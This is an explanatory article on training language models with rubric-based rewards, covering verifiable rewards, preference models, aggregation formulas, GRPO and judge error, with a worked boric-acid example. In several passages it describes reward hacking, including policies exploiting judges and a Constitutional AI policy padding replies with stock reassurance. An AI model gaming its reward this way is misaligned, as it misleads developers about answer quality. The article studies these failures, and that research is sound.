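# Rubrics as rewards: training language models on checklists of criteria

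## Verifiable rewards, preference labels and what lies between them

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking work, such as a student's essay. Developers now use rubrics to train language models. One model answers a prompt, and a second model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A fixed rule usually turns those decisions into a score, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score higher. Developers use this method for tasks such as medical advice or scientific explanation, where good answers vary too much for a program to recognise them, and where a person's choice between two answers leaves out the reasons for it.

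### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Pretraining on a very large body of text sets those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning usually follows, and it trains the model without giving it examples to copy.

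The model being trained is called the policy. At each step, it writes several responses to each prompt in a batch; Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 16 per prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards*. An outside source gives each response a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely and those in low-scoring responses less likely. GRPO, a common choice in rubric experiments, compares each response with the average of its group. The updated policy then answers the next batch of prompts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of how policies exploit their judges, describes a run of 300 steps with 32 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, for a total of 76,800 responses. The only feedback the policy received on each response was its reward.

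Many versions also charge the policy for drifting away from where it began. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, added the penalty to stop their policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to limit over-optimisation of a reward they knew to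 be imperfect. The runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* had no such penalty, so more depended on the reward being right.

### Rewards that a program computes

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often supply the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on open recipes for training language models after pretraining, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its training set had about 30,000 prompts, which were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers and instructions with constraints that code can test. For the mathematics problems, a program extracted the final answer from each response and compared it with the known answer. A correct response earned 10 points and any other earned 0.

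Test scores rose on all three kinds of task, but the average over a wider set of evaluations did not always rise. In the same experiments, the developers found that adding a learned reward model's score to the program's exact score made the results noisier, and they advised against it.

Verifiable rewards require a known answer to check against, and a patient's question about chest pain has no answer key. The checking program also scores only the answer it extracts, so it gives full marks to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, which Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call "spurious reasoning" in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects that accompany the gains, including models that decline to answer less often and whose confidence tracks their accuracy less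 well.

### Rewards learned from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does without the answer key. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, and each pair yields a preference label, a record of which response the person liked better. But the policy will go on to write responses that no contractor has seen, and those need scores too. So the researchers trained a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, to fit

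$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that the response should win about 73% of the time. Only gaps matter, since adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the policy on the pairs themselves, so that the preferred response gains probability relative to the other.

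The approach works on any task where people can choose between answers. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. But a label doesn't include the reason for the choice. The contractors who produced the training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model had to fit a mix of unwritten standards. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Some annotators ranking replies to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries.

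A reward model therefore has to infer what people liked, and it can easily learn to reward features that merely accompany good answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. For each question they prepared a wrong answer, a correct one of about 170 words, and a padded version of the correct one of nearly 480 words. Padding changed how often the correct answer beat the wrong one for all five models, though it should have made no difference. An older model favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against wordiness, were biased against them and could rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed doubt. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026)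 includes bold text and exclamation marks among the features that can raise a score, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds bulleted lists.

Subtracting the effect of length can introduce new errors, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which balancing the training data for length weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response.

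Errors of this kind would do little harm in a model that only graded finished work, but training rewards a policy for exploiting them. In reward hacking, a policy raises its reward while the quality that the reward stands for stays the same or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises an earlier finding that optimising against a learned reward model helps up to a point, after which scores from a more trustworthy reward model begin to fall. *Tulu 3* reports over-optimisation even on prompts where code checked the constraints.

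### Four questions about a reward

Gunjal and colleagues describe rubrics as a "middle ground" between verifiable rewards and preference labels. As a hypothetical example, a rubric for a parent's question about a feverish infant might include three criteria: the response asks the child's age, gives a temperature at which to seek care, and avoids recommending aspirin. Each criterion is judged as met or not met, and the more important ones carry more weight.

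| | Verifiable reward | Preference labels | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The author of the answer key or test | The people who compare responses, mostly without stating it | The author of the criteria, in words |
| Who checks a response? | A program | A reward model that imitates those people | Usually a language model acting as judge |
| How much does one score tell the policy? | Right or wrong | Better or worse, on a continuous scale with no stated meaning | How much of the list the response met |
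| How does it fail? | It ignores whatever the program does not test | It rewards features that go along with being preferred, such as length | The judge errs, or the list omits something |

The clearest advantage of a rubric over preference labels is that anyone can read the standard, object to a particular criterion and have it changed. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, pointed out that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and that even when a developer publishes them, nobody can grasp the standard they collectively imply.

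A rubric makes responses easier to check, but by much less than its checklist form suggests. A criterion such as "Gives a temperature at which to seek care" is hard for a program to test because responses can satisfy it in countless wordings, and some only partly satisfy it. It therefore needs a judge, which in training is nearly always a language model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed, varied the judge, and found that the choice of judge affected the trained policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces this dependence on the judge by tagging each criterion according to how it should be checked. If the response must contain an option letter, a time or the coordinates of a box in an image, code compares the extracted value with the target. A judge scores the remaining criteria.

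There is still reason to expect a judge to do better with a rubric than without one. Mu and colleagues observed that language models classify more accurately when answering a specific question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when rating a response against a long policy all at once. A rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones, though these are still judgements.

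A score gives the policy more information when it separates responses more finely. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a hard question and all of them fall short. A program that awards all or nothing gives all eight a zero, so an algorithm that compares responses within a group has nothing to reinforce. A rubric with ten equally weighted criteria allows eleven different scores, enough to put a near miss above a hopeless attempt. How often this matters is unsettled; *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists it as an open question when right-or-wrong rewards are sufficient and when training needs richer supervision. The rubric doesn't have this advantage over a reward model, which can output any number, but it does let developers look up which criteria a response failed. The policy normally doesn't see those verdicts, because they are combined into a single number first.

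Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a rubric reward is still a proxy. The policy learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, which is not the same as giving good answers. They distinguish two causes of failure. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or the rubric may omit something important, so that even a perfect judge would reward a bad response. A better judge can fix the first problem, but only a better rubric can fix the second. A reward model does not allow this separation, because the same parameters encode both the standard and the check against it.

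### From rules for every prompt to a rubric for each

Researchers trained language models using separate written criteria for quality before anyone called those criteria a rubric. In September 2022 Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind presented Sparrow, a dialogue system with 23 rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Human raters each took one rule, tried to talk the system into breaking it, and recorded whether it had. A model trained on those records estimated the probability that a dialogue broke each rule, and the reward combined the average of these estimates with a preference score. The finished system broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations in which raters tried to make it do so.

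Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published that December, used a language model instead of people to label responses for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and had the model choose between pairs of responses according to one principle drawn at random. They combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with human labels for helpfulness to train a standard preference model. In an earlier, supervised stage, a model had criticised and rewritten its own responses according to similar principles, and the researchers had fine-tuned the policy on the rewritten versions. During reinforcement learning, however, the principles affected the policy only through the preference model's single score. Policies that trained for too long learned to hack this reward by adding stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

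OpenAI's rule-based rewards of 2024 applied rules directly during training. Mu and colleagues argued that first distilling the rules into a reward model can lose detail. They had a language model estimate the probability that each of a set of short propositions was true of a response, for instance that it contains judgemental language, and added a weighted sum of these estimates to the ordinary reward.

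These systems dealt mainly with conduct and applied the same rules across many conversations. Expert content entered rubrics through evaluation. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes a harmful answer. A grader based on GPT-4.1 applies the criteria, and conversation scores range from 0 to 1, according to TechRound. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes a "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations that shows models' weaknesses more clearly. HealthBench was built to measure models, but a score for each conversation, based on its own list of criteria, can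 also serve as a reward.

Two papers in July 2025 used rubrics in that way. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, prepared roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, each with its own list of 7 to 20 criteria, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting scores. Viswanathan and colleagues drew a checklist from each instruction. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) classifies this method as taking a weighted sum over the checklist and then training by DPO.

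Both used instance-specific rubrics, each of which is written for one prompt and would make no sense for another, whereas a constitution applies the same principles to every prompt. Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a prior $P(\mathcal{R})$ over criteria, fixed before any prompt arrives, and a rubric as a draw from $P(\mathcal{R}\mid x)$, the distribution of criteria given the prompt $x$. OpenAI's 2024 rules were an intermediate case, because they varied with the type of reply a request called for, such as a refusal or a full answer, but not with the individual request.

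General criteria leave more for the judge to interpret than specific ones do. With "Choose the response that is less harmful", the kind of guideline that Mu and colleagues quote from constitutions, the judge has to work out what harm would mean in the case at hand. A criterion that names the drug to avoid leaves very little to work out, but somebody has to know the drug and write it down, and do the same for every prompt in the training set. OpenAI asked 262 physicians to do this for 5,000 conversations. For their 40,000 prompts, Gunjal and colleagues used language models to derive the criteria from reference answers, so in their experiments a model both wrote the criteria and checked responses against them.

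## How a rubric turns a response into a reward

Whether physicians or a language model wrote the criteria, training needs a formula that combines the judge's verdicts into one number. When two answers are both flawed, the formula determines which one training reinforces.

### From a prompt to a set of verdicts

Each prompt has its own rubric, which the developers usually prepare before training starts. The policy normally sees only the prompt, while the judge sees the prompt, a response and the criteria. As *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out, a rubric that depends only on the prompt applies the same criteria to every response. If the judge reads one response at a time, the reward doesn't depend on the policy's other responses or the order in which the judge reads them.

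The judge's instructions have to define when a response meets a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues prompted the judge to return a short explanation and a true or false for each numbered criterion. Under their instructions, a response meets a criterion with several parts only if it satisfies all of them. Lists that begin with "such as" are an exception. If a criterion asks for ways to save electricity, such as LED bulbs and lower thermostat settings, a response that mentions only the bulbs still meets it.

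*RuACT* (2026) has similar instructions and also hides the criteria's weights, any reference answer and the policy's private reasoning from the judge. Without the weights, the judge can't be more lenient on the criteria that are worth more. If no usable final answer can be found in a response, every criterion counts as unmet.

### From verdicts to one number

The usual formula is a weighted share of the available points, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 otherwise. Then

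$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

Dividing by the total weight puts rewards from a rubric of 7 criteria on the same scale as rewards from a rubric of 20. If the rubric has only one criterion and a program checks it, the formula reduces to a verifiable reward.

Many rubrics also list faults and give them negative weights. Mahmoud and colleagues handle both kinds of criterion with

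$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ describes the response. A fault with a weight of −3 thus becomes 3 points for every response that avoids it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how the choice of formula affects training, describes another convention: subtract the weights of the faults, divide by the positive weights alone, and cut off the result at 0 and 1. An empty response scores 0 that way, whereas under Mahmoud and colleagues' formula it collects the points for every fault it doesn't commit.

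Implicit aggregation leaves the adding up to the judge. It reads the whole rubric, with a label such as "Essential" or "Optional" on each criterion, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues rescale to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=f_\phi\big(x,y,\{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\big).$$

Here $f_\phi$ is the judge and the $d_j$ are the labelled criteria. Developers don't have to choose numerical weights, and the judge can fail a response for a wrong conclusion even if the rubric gives the conclusion only a fifth of the points. But developers can no longer trace a low reward to a particular criterion. Another option is the statistical model of test questions in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026).

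### From rewards to an update

GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the response stands above or below its group. For $G$ responses to one prompt with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad s_r=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}.$$

Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and some divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the square root. Every token of a response gets that response's advantage, and the sign of the advantage determines whether the token becomes more or less likely. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

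A further rule limits the size of each step. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the response. For each token, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved by the fraction $\epsilon$ in the direction that the advantage favours.

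Because the advantage is relative, shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. The two conventions for faults therefore lead to the same update, except where the cut-off at 0 changes a reward. A small difference in reward can also produce a large advantage. Suppose three responses earn 0.60 and a fourth earns 0.64 because it meets one extra criterion, worth one point out of 25. The fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if its reward had been 1.00. When the responses in a group are nearly alike, one verdict on a minor criterion can determine the whole update, even if the verdict is wrong.

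### Four answers about boric acid

The appendix to Gunjal and colleagues' paper includes a rubric for a chemistry question that asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol, the right answer, or in benzene. The question also covers $K_{sp}$, a constant that describes how soluble an ionic solid is, and emulsifiers, which help unlike liquids mix. The table shows how the rubric scores four invented responses. A response earns one point on the last criterion by avoiding an error.

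| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains this by the polarity of the solvents | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Discusses the role of $K_{sp}$ | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Explains the effect of emulsifiers | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Analyses the chemical properties involved | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Adds extra detail | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
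| Avoids treating boric acid as an ionic compound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 25 | 15 | 23 | 15 | 6 |
| **Reward** | | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| **Advantage** | | 0.04 | 1.37 | 0.04 | −1.45 |

The mean reward is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.24. B scores well above the mean and D well below it, as one would hope. But A and C tie, even though C recommends the wrong solvent. C loses 10 points on the direction and the polarity argument, then recovers 10 by covering $K_{sp}$, emulsifiers and extra detail. Its advantage is slightly positive, so the update makes the wrong answer a little more likely.

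The correct conclusion is at a greater disadvantage than the tie suggests. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so the three responses that name ethanol have a combined advantage of −0.04. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CriPO*, call a criterion suppressed when the responses that meet it have a negative total advantage, or a total of zero if at most half the group met the criterion. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts, more than a quarter of the samples contained a suppressed criterion throughout training.

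For their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the printed weights with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. With these weights, A earns 0.68 and C 0.62, so the wrong answer still scores nearly as high. However, they found in tests that weights made little difference to the trained policy.

An exact-match reward would depend only on the solvent. A, B and D would each earn 1 and C would earn 0, giving advantages of 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for C. This would strongly discourage C's error, but it would not favor B's full explanation over D's bare assertion.

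### Making some criteria compulsory

A gate prevents minor points from making up for a major failure. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, has a simple one:

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any mandatory criterion fails,}\\ 0.40+0.35\,\bar g+0.25\,\bar i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar i$ are the shares of "good-to-have" and "ideal" criteria that the work meets. The argument for it is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate is harmful however well it reads.

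*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses the weighted sum as the reward during training, but sets it to zero if any essential criterion scores below half credit, or if two or more earn only partial credit. It also sets the reward to zero for repetition loops and mixed languages.

The boric acid rubric labels both the direction and the polarity argument as essential. Gating on both breaks the tie between A and C, but it also gives D zero reward, so a correct answer without an explanation scores the same as a wrong one. Gating on the direction alone scores the correct answer higher.

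*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a softer rule, which sorts the criteria into a few groups and pays for a group only if all its criteria hold. With $q_i=1$ when a response complies with criterion $i$, including by avoiding a fault, the reward is

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k},\qquad \tilde w_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|,$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$. Under a plain weighted sum, meeting a criterion always earns the same amount. Here it earns nothing unless the response meets the rest of the group too, so an isolated fact brings no reward and the last missing piece brings the whole group's points.

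One could apply this to boric acid by forming three groups: direction, polarity and chemical properties (14 points); $K_{sp}$ and the ionic error (5); and emulsifiers and extra detail (6). The next table compares the rules, with advantages in brackets.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 (0.04) | 0.92 (1.37) | 0.60 (0.04) | 0.24 (−1.45) |
| Exact match on the solvent | 1 (0.58) | 1 (0.58) | 0 (−1.73) | 1 (0.58) |
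| Gate on direction and polarity | 0.60 (0.55) | 0.92 (1.36) | 0 (−0.96) | 0 (−0.96) |
| Gate on direction only | 0.60 (0.46) | 0.92 (1.37) | 0 (−1.26) | 0.24 (−0.57) |
| Three all-or-nothing groups | 0.56 (0.43) | 0.76 (1.15) | 0.44 (0.00) | 0 (−1.58) |

Grouping puts A ahead of C, but D still finishes last despite naming the right solvent. No rule in the table is best in every respect, so the choice depends on how bad a wrong conclusion is compared with a thin answer.

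*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared different rules by training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions under each one, with identically worded criteria. A language model then gave the results two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own criteria, and appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria held out from training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

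| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| All-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Implicit aggregation | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Only the aggregation rule changed, so it must explain the gap of roughly ten points between the weighted sum and the alternatives. It can't explain the whole decline, because every trained model scored well below the untrained one on appropriateness. In science, grouping the original criteria or using implicit aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points.

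Strict rules can also leave too little variation in rewards for training. The researchers' full method rewrites each group of criteria as a single requirement. When they merged these requirements into one that a response had to pass or fail as a whole, about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses had identical rewards within the group, and so produced no update.

### When a criterion describes a fault

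It is easy to give a criterion a negative weight but word it so that correct answers satisfy it. In the published boric acid rubric, the criterion about the ionic error has a weight of −1, but its text says that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that ionic $K_{sp}$ values are decisive. The judge therefore marks the criterion as met when a response avoids the error, and the formula subtracts a point.

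Response B earns 22 points on the positive criteria. The weights now add up to 23, so under the plain weighted sum B earns 21/23, or 0.91, for avoiding the error, and would earn 22/23, or 0.96, for committing it. With the same wording, Mahmoud and colleagues' formula gives 0.88 for avoiding the error and 0.92 for committing it. Under either formula, training would push the policy towards the error.

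The remedy is to give a criterion worded as "avoids the error" a positive weight and one worded as "commits the error" a negative weight. Gunjal and colleagues say in a footnote that they phrase pitfalls positively and give credit for satisfying them, which works for the boric acid criterion. But the medical rubric in the same appendix, for a question about treating acidosis with bicarbonate, has a pitfall that begins "Does not mention the risks". Taken literally, this describes a fault, so positive credit would reward a response for leaving out the risks.

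Clear instructions to the judge can prevent some of this confusion. Mahmoud and colleagues tell their judge to report whether a criterion describes the response, not whether the response is good, so a concise answer does not meet "Is overly verbose". *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* uses a separate prompt for pitfalls. The judge reports whether the response commits the mistake, including by omission, and the scoring code then reverses the verdict. Neither safeguard helps if the rubric writer has worded a criterion as the opposite of what its sign implies.

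### Choices about judging, and their cost

A response can earn partial credit on a criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* allows half credit for criteria that need a judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has the judge score each criterion from 0 to 100 and averages 25 such scores to reduce noise.

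Finer scores separate more responses, but only if the scores are far enough apart. When code measures how closely a text matches its target, a response with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9, so *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* stretches the scores within each group before adding them up. Partial credit doesn't always help. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, four levels of credit per group gave an appropriateness score of 36.3, compared with 36.8 for pass-or-fail scoring.

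Code suits criteria that involve counting or matching, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, because language models are poor at checking them. Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write a checking program whenever it was confident that one would be exact, and averaged the program's result with the judge's score. Whether this helped depended on the starting model. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, a model that had already learned to follow instructions satisfied all the constraints 75.3% of the time after training with the programs and 73.8% without them. For a model that had not already learned to follow instructions, the programs lowered the figure from 55.3% to 51.7%. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* instead gives the judge a Python interpreter to use while grading.

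The developers must also decide whether the judge considers the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges, found separate calls more reliable, and suggests that a judge working through a long list is more likely to overlook something. On Mahmoud and colleagues' medical data, though, separate calls changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 percentage points.

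The number of calls differs enormously. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training set had 12,519 prompts. The policy wrote 16 responses to each and went through the set five times, which makes

$$12{,}519\times16\times5\approx1.0\text{ million responses}.$$

Grading each response against its whole rubric in one call takes about a million judge calls. A sample of 500 of the prompts had 12,956 criteria, or about 26 per prompt, so making a separate call for each criterion would bring the total to about 26 million.

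The cost grows much more slowly than the number of calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) bought about 5,000 verdicts from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. They paid $1.84 when each call covered one criterion and $1.01 when each call covered a whole rubric. At those rates, 26 million verdicts would cost roughly $9,500 or $5,200, though the actual price depends on the length of the responses and rubrics. Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text, produced the same number of verdicts for six cents, or about $330 for 26 million.

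Comparing responses with one another takes more judge calls than scoring each one separately. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the judge compare every pair of responses on every criterion and builds the reward from each response's win rates. A group of 8 responses contains 28 pairs, so a rubric with 4 criteria requires 112 calls, compared with 8 when the judge scores each response once against the whole rubric. The model trained this way averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, against 57.9 when the same kind of reward was built from separate scores for each response. However, the same model served as judge in both training and the benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's particular preferences.

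Repeated scoring also takes a lot of computing time. Viswanathan and colleagues needed 92 hours on eight H100 graphics processors to grade their data with 25 scores per criterion, whereas training took about 3 hours. Using 5 scores per criterion reduced the grading time to 40 hours. Results on two benchmarks stayed about as good, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Other uses for the verdicts

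The same verdicts can help choose which prompts a model trains on. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* had the starting model answer each prompt eight times and kept the prompt only if at least one answer earned no credit on an essential criterion. This removed prompts that the model already handled reliably, cutting one collection from 38,870 prompts to 9,551.

A developer can similarly use verdicts to filter responses, keeping the highest-scoring ones as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Of the four boric acid answers, the developer would probably keep only B. Two related experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the examples. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fine-tuned a model on responses published alongside a large rubric collection, and appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3, although a larger model lost 12 points on a science test. Xia and colleagues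 fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on responses written with a rubric's guidance, and its average score fell from 64.2 to 58.8.

Checklist scores can also be used to build preference pairs. Viswanathan and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt, scored both against the checklist, and labelled the one with the higher weighted average as preferred. To remove pairs that were too similar, they kept only the 40% with the largest difference on at least one criterion, then trained on those with DPO. A pair can pass this filter and still get a meaningless label. A and C differ completely on five criteria and would pass easily, but their totals are equal, so the label would depend on noise in the judge's scores.

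Self-distillation addresses the loss of information when many verdicts become one number. If no response in a group meets a criterion, GRPO can't reinforce meeting it. In CriPO, Xia and colleagues show the same model the best response in the group together with the criteria it didn't meet. The model's next-token probabilities then shift towards a version of the response that would meet them, and the policy trains to match those probabilities without seeing the criteria. The method trains this way only on the tokens that account for 95% of the shift. When the model wrote full answers with this prompt, the best of four met between 43% and 64% of the criteria that the policy had missed, so the policy could often meet the criteria once it was shown them.

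CriPO prompts the model to remove the passages that meet suppressed criteria. It treats tokens as part of those passages if the prompted model gives them a probability below 10%. If the response has a negative advantage, CriPO cancels the penalty on these tokens or replaces it with a small positive advantage.

CriPO raised the average score of the 4-billion-parameter model to 72.4, compared with 69.1 for ordinary GRPO, and added about 7% to training time. All five benchmarks in that average use rubric scores, so they can't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubrics don't measure. The search for relevant passages is imprecise. Of the tokens it selected, 44% were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, and 22% carried factual content.

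## What the mathematics of rubric rewards establishes

Researchers have proved several results about rubric rewards. Each proof settles what follows from its assumptions, but real rubrics and judges often break them.

### One criterion and an imperfect judge

Gunjal and colleagues remark that RLVR is a special case of their method, in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program checks. This is true of the formula, which is the same whether a program or a language model returns the verdict, but the formula doesn't capture how reliable that verdict is. The success of training with exact checks is therefore no evidence that training with a language model as judge will work, because that depends on how the judge errs.

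Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that a judge passes a response that doesn't meet the criterion, and $\rho^-$ the probability that it fails one that does. Let $r^*$ be 1 if the response truly meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. If the error rates depend on nothing else, the judge's reward $\tilde r$ averages

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves a signal scaled by $J$. A judge that passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones has $J = 1 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.7$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves, for an idealised version of training, that wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative.

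That is reassuring only if the judge errs equally often on every kind of wrong answer. Suppose instead that the judge passes every wrong answer that opens with a confident diagnosis, that these make up 20% of wrong answers, and that it fails all the others. $J$ is still 0.7, but a wrong answer with a confident diagnosis now earns 1 and a right answer earns 0.9 on average, so training favours the wrong answer. Software tests can also make uneven errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training on faulty tests did not increase the number of wrong programs overall, but nearly half of the reward that the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in particular tasks.

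When a rubric has several criteria, the judge's errors also change the criteria's relative weights. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain $\Delta_k$ as its average score among responses that meet it, minus its average score among those that don't. For met-or-not verdicts, this is the criterion's $J$. A criterion with weight $w_k$ has an effective weight of $w_k\Delta_k$ in the expected reward. Suppose three criteria have equal weights but gains of 0.4, 0.4 and 1. On average, a response that meets only the first two earns less than a response that meets only the third. With the language model Mistral-7B as judge, gains averaged 0.71 and had a standard deviation of about 0.37.

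Fan and colleagues tried to correct the reward by equalising the gains using the true labels, but this usually made the rankings worse. With the judge's continuous scores, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Equalising involves dividing by the gain, which magnifies the noise in criteria with small gains, the ones the judge handles badly. The correct ranking in these tests ordered responses by how many criteria they truly met, so the tests measure how faithfully a reward follows the rubric, not how good the rubric is.

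### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask which ranking errors do the most damage. Let $r^*$ now be the true quality of a response and $r$ the proxy reward used in training, and suppose that a function $f$ turns one into the other, so that $r=f(r^*)$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best possible policy is

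$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

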